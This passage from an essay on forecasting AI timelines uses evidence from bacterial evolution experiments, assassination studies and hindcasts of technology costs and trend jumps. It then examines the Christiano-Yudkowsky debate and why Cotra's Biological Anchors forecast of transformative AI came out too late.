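Both curves begin at a fitness of 1 and rise ever more slowly. The hyperbola approaches a ceiling of 1 + a, so the bacteria would eventually stop improving. The power law has no ceiling, and once t is large, every tenfold increase in the number of generations multiplies fitness by about the same factor.

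Wiser and colleagues fitted a power law and a hyperbola to data from the first 20,000 generations and projected each curve to 50,000. This was a hindcast, a test that predicts known results using only earlier data. The power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. A smooth trend could therefore be extrapolated to two and a half times its original length, even though the underlying mutations were random.

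The result is less encouraging for someone forecasting in real time. In 1994, Lenski and Michael Travisano used a hyperbola to describe the first 10,000 generations, which was reasonable given their data. Curves that look almost the same over the period already measured can diverge later, and Wiser and colleagues could see which had done better because they had the later measurements. Lenski's laboratory also kept the food, temperature and daily dilution constant, whereas AI developers' budgets, chips and regulations change while they work.

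### One flask learns to eat citrate

The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't consume when oxygen is present. Biologists use this inability to help identify the species. A population that could consume citrate would have a large extra supply of food, but for more than 30,000 generations none evolved the ability. By about generation 31,500, bacteria in one of the twelve flasks had begun to use it. As they got better at using citrate, their population grew several-fold and the broth became visibly cloudier. None of the other eleven populations evolved the ability in the first 50,000 generations.

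Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, considered two explanations. The ability might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that had already changed in some other way. They could test these explanations using the frozen samples. If a single rare mutation was responsible, bacteria revived from any point in the population's history should be equally likely to evolve the ability again. If earlier changes were needed, only bacteria from later samples should be likely to do so.

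The researchers revived bacteria from many points in that population's past and let them evolve again. In the first set of replays, 4 of 72 new populations evolved the ability to use citrate, and all 4 descended from late samples. In larger tests, they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. Some change by generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability more likely to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before it appeared.

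This is contingency in the sense of causal dependence. But even from the late samples, most replays did not produce citrate users within the time allowed, so chance remained important after the preparation was complete. The fitness curves at generation 20,000 would have shown nothing unusual about this flask, because they measured growth on glucose and could not show that the population was getting close to using citrate.

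Other microbiologists have questioned how much the citrate result depends on the laboratory's routine. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported in the Journal of Bacteriology that they had isolated 46 independent citrate-using strains of *E. coli*, some after as few as a dozen generations. They grew the bacteria with plenty of citrate and little or nothing else to eat, so even a weak ability to use it was valuable. In Lenski's flasks, the bacteria got fresh glucose every day, and a slight ability to use citrate brought little benefit before the next transfer.

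The two findings are compatible because an innovation can be contingent under one set of incentives and almost routine under another. The innovation was rare and depended on history in Lenski's conditions, but it happened repeatedly in conditions that rewarded it strongly. AI development is more like the 2016 experiment, since companies and governments are pursuing advanced capabilities deliberately and at great expense. Still, a strong incentive helps only when small steps towards the goal bring some reward. If a capability needs an idea with no useful halfway version, extra money will produce it much less reliably.

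### Bullets that missed

In 1939, bad weather stopped Adolf Hitler from flying back to Berlin after a speech in a Munich beer hall, so he left early to catch a train. Had he stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. In 1976, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders instead. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, use such cases as a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people or countries into groups much as a researcher would.

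Jones and Olken compare assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. They argue that once somebody has fired the gun or set off the bomb, the leader's survival is largely a matter of luck. A simple comparison of countries with and without assassinations would be misleading, because assassins attack more often in wartime and in autocracies, where change may already be on the way.

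They started from a list of 2,440 leaders of 187 countries between 1875 and 2004 and searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts on their lives. They left out coups and plots that the authorities uncovered in advance. This gave 298 attempts, of which 59 killed the leader. For the main comparison they kept the 251 serious attempts, in which the attacker actually used the weapon. Guns killed the leader in 31% of those cases and explosives in only 7%, so the analysis adjusts for the type of weapon:

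change in institutions = β × (1 if the leader died, 0 if not) + adjustments + error

Here β is the average difference between a hit and a miss. If luck decided which attempts succeeded, the two groups of countries should have looked alike beforehand, and they mostly did. Jones and Olken compared them on eight characteristics, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed noticeably, and one such difference in eight comparisons is not surprising.

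A country counted as a democracy if it scored above zero on a standard index that runs from autocratic to democratic. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to have become a democracy a year later than when the autocrat survived the attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow lawful procedures. When the target led a democracy, the estimated effect on the democracy measure was about minus 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

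These averages rest on few cases. The standard errors that Jones and Olken report imply a 95% range of about 2 to 24 percentage points for autocrats. Roughly 35 of the leaders killed were autocrats, so an effect of 13 points corresponds to four or five additional moves to democracy in 130 years. The estimate changes little under most changes to the method. It is 12 points when the comparison group includes only leaders who were wounded and lived, but falls to about 10 and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only the first attempt on each leader.

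The null result for democracies is even less precise. Its 95% range runs from about minus 17 to plus 15 points, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. The difference between autocracies and democracies could also be due to chance. There is good reason to expect a difference, because courts, legislatures and elections limit what a democratic leader can change, and a successor inherits the same limits. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

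The effects seem to have lasted for at least a decade. Ten years after an attempt, countries whose autocrat had died were 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies than countries whose autocrat had survived. After twenty years the gap was only about 2 points, so some killings may have brought forward a change that would have come anyway. However, changes of leader were still about 21 points more likely to be lawful between 11 and 20 years after an autocrat's death, which suggests a more lasting effect.

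Jones and Olken also found that whether an assassination attempt succeeded made no detectable difference to whether a new war began. Taken literally, they remark, this suggests that the First World War might have started even if Franz Ferdinand had survived the attack in Sarajevo. The archduke is not in their data, because he was the heir and not the ruler. An average over many countries also can't rule out an exception, and few of those countries had allies and army timetables like Austria-Hungary's in 1914. In wars already under way, the death of a leader appeared to intensify small conflicts and, on weaker evidence, to shorten large ones.

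Jones and Olken also compared both successful and failed assassination attempts with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. This comparison is more speculative, because attempts are not random. They estimated that a successful attempt on an autocrat raised the chance of a move to democracy by about 13 percentage points, while a failed one slightly lowered it, perhaps because survivors crack down on their opponents. Only about a quarter of attempts succeed, so an attempt raises the chance by about 3 points on average. A forecaster who knew that an attempt was coming, but not whether it would succeed, should hardly change their central forecast but should be less confident in it, because the country's path would now depend on the result.

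### From many runs to a single race

The song and bacteria experiments both suggest that totals repeat while particular winners and innovations do not. People in Music Lab downloaded about the same number of songs whether or not they could see each other's choices, and the twelve flasks of bacteria followed similar fitness curves. In autocracies, by contrast, the accident changed the outcome for the whole country because one person held so much of the power. The bacterial experiment also had an exception, the ability to use citrate, which multiplied the size of one population. A total seems less likely to repeat when a single event can affect a large part of it. Frontier AI depends on a few companies and chip suppliers, which may have the kind of influence over its progress that an autocrat has over a country.

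These experiments are also hard to apply to AI because the flasks were isolated from one another, as were the music worlds, whereas AI laboratories copy useful things that others publish or release. If bacteria could have swapped genes between flasks, the ability to use citrate might have spread to all twelve soon after it appeared in one, and the date it first appeared in any flask would have been the one that mattered.

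An AI timeline usually concerns a first appearance of this kind. Suppose that twelve laboratories work separately, and each would take an average of 120 years to make some discovery that arrives at random. The first success would come after an average of 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Adding laboratories reduces both the average wait and the standard deviation, but the two remain equal. Simultaneous invention, in which several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, suggests that many discoveries are less random than this. If discoveries become likely only after certain earlier steps, as the use of citrate did, laboratories that share those steps will tend to make them at about the same time.

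Reruns also make it possible to estimate the odds of an outcome, though even twelve runs give only a rough estimate. One citrate-using flask out of twelve is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a chance of anywhere from 0.2% to 38% for each flask. A single run in which the event happened is compatible with any chance from 2.5% upwards. Deep learning has only one history, so its success when it came is consistent both with near inevitability by then and with considerable luck.

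Researchers could apply Jones and Olken's method to AI by comparing, for example, projects that narrowly won a grant with projects that narrowly lost one. This would measure how luck affects a project, but not how it affects the date when the world reaches a given AI milestone, because other laboratories respond. If a rival makes the same discovery a few months later, the world loses much less time than the unlucky project does, but it may lose more if many others were waiting to build on that project's results.

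## How well past technology trends predicted the future

The hindcast of Lenski's bacteria used early data to predict later fitness, but the bacteria evolved under constant laboratory conditions. Technologies develop amid wars, recessions and lucky inventions, so hindcasts of their costs give a better idea of how much ordinary accidents alter a real trend. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of these hindcasts in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

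### Accidents that don't wear off

Farmer and Lafond start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They assume that the cost of other technologies also changes by a roughly constant percentage each year, so that the logarithm of the cost follows a straight line. Accidents push the cost off that line, and a forecaster has to decide whether it will come back. The two possibilities are:

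fixed trend line: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and e(t) and n(t) are that year's noise.

Suppose a product costs $100 and usually gets 10% cheaper each year, but a factory fire keeps the price at $100 for an extra year. On a fixed trend line, the fire has no lasting effect, and next year's price should be $81. In a random walk, the price falls by 10% from its current level, to $90, and the product reaches every later price a year late.

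Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk with drift gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. In this model, accidents shift the level of the trend but don't change the drift, which is the average yearly change. The combined effect of accidents grows with the square root of time, while the effect of the drift grows in proportion to time.

### How wrong a forecast should be

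The model also implies how large the errors should be:

normalised mean squared error = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster uses the last m yearly changes in cost to predict the cost τ years ahead. Farmer and Lafond divide the error in the logarithm of the cost by K, the estimated standard deviation of the technology's yearly shocks, so that they can pool steady technologies with erratic ones. They then square these normalised errors and average them.

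The term τ comes from future shocks, one for each year ahead. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m noisy changes, and any error in that average grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the records go back, a wrong trend adds more expected error than future shocks do. The fraction at the front accounts for having to estimate the noise too. It doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but adds only about 7% when m is 33.

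Past accidents can distort a forecast as much as future ones. If a lucky invention halved a product's cost during the ten years a forecaster studied, the forecaster would mistake that one-time drop for part of the trend. The predicted cost ten years ahead would then be, on average, half the actual cost.

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice, shocks often persist into the next year, partly because most of the records are yearly averages, and a shortage that starts in the autumn raises the average for two years. Farmer and Lafond therefore add a fraction θ of each year's shock to the following year's change. This correction for autocorrelation makes the expected errors larger.

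### Thousands of forecasts, many of them about milk

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they estimated the drift from six years of records and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated this. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

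The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But without the correction for autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two, so a typical error was about 40% larger than expected. With the correction (θ = 0.63), the predicted and actual errors agreed well at almost every forecast length from 1 to 20 years.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the errors match, so that agreement is less impressive than it sounds. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, they got an average of about 0.25, which is too low to account for the errors. Something else may be enlarging them, such as drifts that slowly change. But forecasts became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond used more years of history, as they should if drifts are fairly stable. A single value of θ also matched the errors at 20 different distances, which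 was not guaranteed.

The tests also showed little sign that extreme errors were more common than the model implies. Several of the technologies went through clear breaks in trend, and the tests included the resulting errors, but these breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few records are long enough to test this.

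The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence. The forecasts overlap, so one oil crisis can cause large errors in dozens of them, and long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. The price of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight and when they removed half the technologies at random, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the milk data. But of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are computer hardware, so most of the evidence still comes from industries very unlike AI.

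### From cost errors to years

The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, a drift of 0.50 on the logarithmic scale, with noise of 0.24. If a forecaster had 15 yearly changes to work from, and we ignore autocorrelation, the normalised squared error of a forecast 5 years ahead is 14/12 × (5 + 25/15), or 7.8. Multiplying its square root, 2.8, by the noise gives a typical error of 0.67 on the logarithmic scale. This is a factor of about 1.95 in cost, or about 1.3 years of progress at a drift of 0.50 a year.

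The typical error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of 2.9, or about 2.1 years of progress. An error of that size would matter a great deal to a chip company, but the forecast fall in cost over the same period is 148-fold, so the forecast would still capture most of the change. Correcting for autocorrelation (θ = 0.63) raises the typical error to about 1.7 years of progress for five-year forecasts and 2.8 years for ten-year forecasts.

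Farmer and Lafond noticed that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. They had no prior reason to expect this, and suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. The pattern affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of costs, because a fast trend also recovers quickly from setbacks. The table applies the same calculation to four of their technologies, again assuming 15 yearly changes and no autocorrelation.

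| Technology | Drift towards lower cost | Noise | Expected fall in cost over 10 years | Typical error after 10 years | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.5-fold | factor of 1.25 | 5.5 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | factor of 2.9 | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | factor of 39 | 4.4 |

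A ten-year forecast of DNA sequencing costs could easily be wrong by a factor of 39, yet be off by only about four years on when costs reach a given level. The same calculation converts the drift and noise of any trend into a range of arrival times, which is useful for predicting dates.

For solar modules, by contrast, the price noise in a typical year is larger than the drift, so predictions of whether they will be cheaper next year are only somewhat better than guesses. Over longer periods the drift outweighs the noise, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

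### The technologies that dropped out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond excluded include crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity. They reasonably wanted to study technologies that were improving, but they used each technology's full record to identify them. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have had the later part of that record. The hindcasts therefore measure how well we can forecast technologies that turn out to improve, which is easier than forecasting without knowing whether a technology will improve.

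The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use two years later, powering the Vanguard I satellite. Between 1956 and 2013, the inflation-adjusted cost of solar modules per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States varied widely but generally rose, by a factor of two or three. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Someone choosing between the two technologies in 1958 had almost no cost history to extrapolate, so they could not have used a random-walk model to predict which one's costs would trend downward.

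AI has already shown sustained improvement, so it would have passed the filter. A harder problem is that Farmer and Lafond measured the cost of making things that already existed, such as a kilogram of polystyrene or a watt of solar capacity, rather than the arrival of new capabilities. Their results apply fairly directly to the price of computation. But advanced AI doesn't exist yet, and cost records for existing technologies don't show when a new one will arrive.

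Training compute is also a quantity that people buy, so its growth depends on budgets as well as prices. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work led them to suspect that production strays from an exponential trend more systematically than cost does. If so, projections of training compute should have wider error margins than the hindcasts of costs suggest.

What drives the trend also matters. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested an alternative rule, Wright's law, on 51 products and technologies. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, so improvement comes from production rather than the passage of time. Forecasts based on Wright's law were about as accurate as those based on simple time trends, even though they used the true figures for future production.

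Total production usually grows at a steady rate, so a rule that ties cost to production usually makes the same prediction as one that ties cost to time. If production doubles every three years, for example, "20% cheaper per doubling" means "20% cheaper every three years." The predictions differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. As Lafond and colleagues explain, a history of uneven growth would let forecasters measure production's effect on cost more precisely, but most industries don't have such a history.

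Years of smooth growth in AI can hide how vulnerable the trend is. Suppose a financial crisis halved the growth of investment in AI. The date of advanced AI would hardly change if progress depended only on time, but progress would slow for as long as the slump lasted if it depended on the amount of work and computation. Both assumptions could fit the data from before the crisis equally well.

### Looking for jumps

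Farmer and Lafond studied the size of ordinary forecast errors. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for extraordinary errors, where an invention put some measure of technology far ahead of its previous trend.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. They then picked cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They measured each jump in years:

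size of jump = progress since the last data point ÷ previous yearly progress − years that actually passed

If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years' worth of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same comparison used percentage growth.

In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of more than 10 years of progress, 39 of which were more than 100 years. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because some events affected several measures. Many of the trends before these jumps were so sparse or irregular that a large deviation was not really surprising. They judged that only ten events had caused a jump of more than 100 years that clearly broke an established trend.

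About a third of the trends contained at least one of those clear, century-sized jumps. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps. The average rate was about one jump per thousand years of each trend, but this figure means little because some of the records go back thousands of years and have very few early data points. Neither of the two AI measures in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump of even ten years.

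The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the jump is 11 or 13 years. Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger when the earlier trend was slow. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years because the record for the tallest structure had risen so little since the pyramids.

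AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, so in a fast-moving field its count misses smaller jumps that matter. Effective compute in AI grows about tenfold a year, so a jump would have to be a ten-billion-fold improvement to qualify. The count would omit a three-year jump, even though it would move a forecast from 2032 to 2029.

Some inventions that caused a sudden jump also sped up later progress. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year. After a new family of materials appeared, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The record speed of aircraft grew about eight times as fast after the flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, in 1956.

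Farmer and Lafond found steady trends while AI Impacts found centuries of progress arriving at once, partly because AI Impacts selected for jumps. The two studies also measured different things. Farmer and Lafond tracked the costs of products, which usually reflect the work of many manufacturers. AI Impacts mostly tracked records, such as the highest altitude or the fastest Atlantic crossing, which a single project can break. The arrival of advanced AI would be a record in this sense, because it depends on the best system anywhere, not the average one.

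### What the atomic bomb does and doesn't show

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a jump. Grace (2015) recounts in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. AI Impacts estimates that the first jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Extrapolating from chemical explosives could not have predicted it, because the bomb used a different source of energy. Physicists who knew about fission could estimate how much energy a kilogram of uranium might release, which made their knowledge far more useful than the trend.

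AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak. The first nuclear bombs were enormously expensive, so a forecast of the cost of destruction might have held up in 1945, even though a forecast of how much one aircraft could destroy would have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Both measures are legitimate, and which is more relevant to advanced AI depends on whether its first version will be cheap enough to use widely and whether a single expensive copy would be enough to matter.

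People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have another sudden change in mind. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor, rather than the power of bombs. In a pile, each generation of neutrons splits atoms and releases the next generation. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 more, the reaction dies away, and less than 0.01% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If they lead to 1,001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. A builder who steadily adds uranium therefore sees very little happen until each neutron leads, on average, to more than one other. Yudkowsky thinks that AI which improves AI could behave similarly.

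### Is AI an industry or an invention?

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued about these precedents with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects much smoother progress. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano says that he expects AI to develop like computers, aircraft, solar panels or almost any other technology, and that Yudkowsky expects it to be like nuclear weapons.

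Christiano argues that large jumps in technology happen mainly in areas that receive little money and attention. A new invention usually starts out too weak to matter much. By the time it can affect the whole economy, many people are working on it, they have already made the easy improvements, and each new advance is small compared with what exists. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a leap, but it needed years of improvement before it was important, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. Christiano regards the atomic bomb as close to the largest jump that is plausible, and even that took several years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

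Yudkowsky objects to treating smooth progress as the default. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he says he thinks a slightly worse version of a technology often has a much smaller effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced almost no power. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but nowhere near a tenth of our effect on the world. He also suspects that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find an industry that has one. He says world economic output is smooth because it adds up a vast number of small things, and he expects it to stay smooth until an AI can bypass the ordinary economy altogether.

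Christiano replies that developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He argues that if general intelligence is valuable, developers will build weak and expensive versions of it early. This seems a good answer to the chimpanzee example, but it doesn't show that the weak versions will come long before the strong ones, or that their usefulness will rise steadily.

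The limited historical record favours Christiano. Costs in established industries are fairly predictable, and clear jumps of a century's worth of progress are uncommon even in a collection chosen to contain them. The growth of training compute since 2021 also fits his picture of a large industry scaling up. But neither study includes a technology that could take over the work of improving itself, which is the property Yudkowsky cares about most. He says he expects AI to be different from earlier technologies, so base rates are weak evidence against him, but he can't draw much support from them either. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's view makes few predictions anyone could check in advance.

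The two of them disagreed about how surprising DeepMind's success at the board game Go had been. During the conversation, Christiano raised his estimate of how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's AlphaZero program had been from about five years to about ten.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the disagreement as being about whether improvement will come from existing systems moving along their present curves or from new kinds of system on much steeper ones. Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, replied that sudden progress while developers are training a system matters only if the finished system is much better than its predecessor. If the finished system is still on trend, a forecast based on that trend remains accurate.

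Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a precise disagreement when they discussed an AI that improves itself until it is vastly more capable than people. They agreed that a system needing two years to do this would come before one needing two hours. Christiano guessed that the time required would halve every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so by his guess the slower system would finish improving itself more than a decade before anyone could otherwise build the faster one. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap between the two would be even two years. Both could accept the same forecast of computing power for 2030 and still disagree about whether there would be any useful warning before AI became vastly more capable than people.

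## Compute-based models of AI timelines and the sources of their errors

*Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to forecast the date of advanced AI from trends in computing power. Her median date for transformative AI, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was about 2052. Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra published her assumptions in full, so we can work out which ones put the date so late, and whether anyone could have known better at the time.

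### How Cotra turned compute into a date

Cotra began with the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the figure, so she made six estimates by comparison with biology. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes them. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs during childhood. The evolution anchor is the computation that nervous systems performed as evolution led from the first creatures with neurons to humans.

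For three more anchors, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need roughly as much compute to run as a brain does, with an allowance for less efficient design. From this she estimated the model's likely number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, and then used earlier machine-learning results to estimate how many examples it would take to train a model of that size. The compute per example depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait months, so the three anchors assume short, medium and long waits. Her sixth anchor took the number of parameters from the human genome and assumed long waits.

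She weighted the six estimates and combined them into one probability distribution, which ran from about 10^24 to 10^50 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

Next she projected how much effective compute a large developer could afford in each later year. This depended on spending, on the price of computation (which she expected to halve about every two and a half years) and on algorithmic progress. The last step compares the two:

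probability of transformative AI by year t = share of the distribution below the effective compute affordable in year t

Strictly, this is the probability that somebody could afford to train such a system by then, not that somebody will have trained one.

A simplified version makes it easier to see what drives the answer:

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

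If the gap was twelve orders of magnitude in 2020 and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would take just under 22 years to close, until 2042. Cotra's median was later, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing at its early pace.

### The growth rate that was too low

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, examines what went wrong using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model, had expected about 3.6-fold. In the simplified version of the model, the faster growth moves the date from 2042 to about 2032. The threshold would have to be wrong by more than five orders of magnitude to move the date that much.

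Cotra's forecasts of spending and computing prices were close to what happened. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 200%. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of training compute alone, so one of his two 3.6 figures may be a mistake, but that wouldn't change which input had the largest error. Correcting only algorithmic progress brings the simplified date to 2033.

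Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other main inputs. Her principal source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute newer image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had risen by nearly 70% a year.

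She then lowered this figure to about 30%, an adjustment in the wrong direction, though her reasons were sensible. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test such as image recognition, but not at transformative AI, which nobody had yet built. A transformative system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains, while the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

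If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time unadjusted, the simplified date would have been 2038. Her adjustment therefore accounts for three to four years of the error, and the study's low figure accounts for about five more.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research and so speed up the growth of effective compute. He divided the work into tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the result, AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

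Alexander gives the model's original median as 2043, though other accounts say 2040. Crox's corrections move it to about 2030. Alexander attributes the whole change to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those alone brought the date only to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. So Davidson's compute threshold may have been wrong as well as his growth rate, although the new threshold depends on a percentage that is very hard to check.

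### Accident of history or measurement mistake?

Most of the error in Cotra's forecast seems to come from poor measurement of a trend that was already under way, rather than from a surprising event. The obvious candidate for a lucky event after 2020 is the success of ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of money into AI, but Cotra's estimate of spending was nearly right. The money also paid for more researchers, who may have found better algorithms sooner, so events could explain some of the error.

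Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs would lead us to expect this, because Cotra had only seven years of data on algorithms and was forecasting about thirty years ahead. With those numbers, uncertainty about the trend adds more than four times as much to the expected squared error as future shocks do.

Chance affected what evidence was available to forecasters. If Hernandez and Brown had studied language models instead of image classifiers, Cotra might have started from a much higher rate of algorithmic progress, which would have changed her forecast even though AI itself was no different.

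Many readers thought some of the anchors Cotra used to set her thresholds were absurd, but the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The result was close to that of the most plausible anchor alone, a model of about the brain's size that works over hours to days. Alexander also says it is still hard to tell whether this was luck or averaging working as it should.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled the late date in advance. If Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again, through ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deceit. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, as opinion around her moved in the same direction. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and much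 less to events.

The reply was that Hernandez and Brown had written the only usable study at the time, which left Cotra little freedom. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes that made the date earlier, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date from the start.

Social pressure on Cotra can't explain the low figure in a study she didn't write. It could explain why she lowered that figure further, since she said there was "massive room for judgment" about the adjustment. It could also have affected how she weighted the anchors. But her revision came before ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more than anything earlier had, and this timing counts somewhat against the social pressure explanation.

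### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that no adjustment for algorithmic progress could capture. He also argued that 2050 was too late even under Cotra's assumptions, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better in the meantime. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2052, the chance that at least one does is 75%.

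Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than the mechanism he proposed. Alexander sees only two changes in AI's trends so far. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when developers began letting models use more compute while answering. Alexander doesn't think the second change was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

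Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the elaborate model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That assumption has caused little error so far. The input that mattered most was the forecast of algorithmic progress, and he mentioned almost as an aside that it rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought her range was too narrow because she had entered growth rates as single numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report* makes the same criticism. Her distribution for the threshold covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she allowed no uncertainty in how fast the world would approach it.

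The commenter wanted a wider range and a later date because computing prices had recently been halving only about every three and a half years. Someone replied that a wider range also makes very early dates more likely. That reply looks right in hindsight, since Cotra's range gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. It is much easier to notice that a model leaves out some uncertainty than to know which way the error will go.

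### The AI Futures Model

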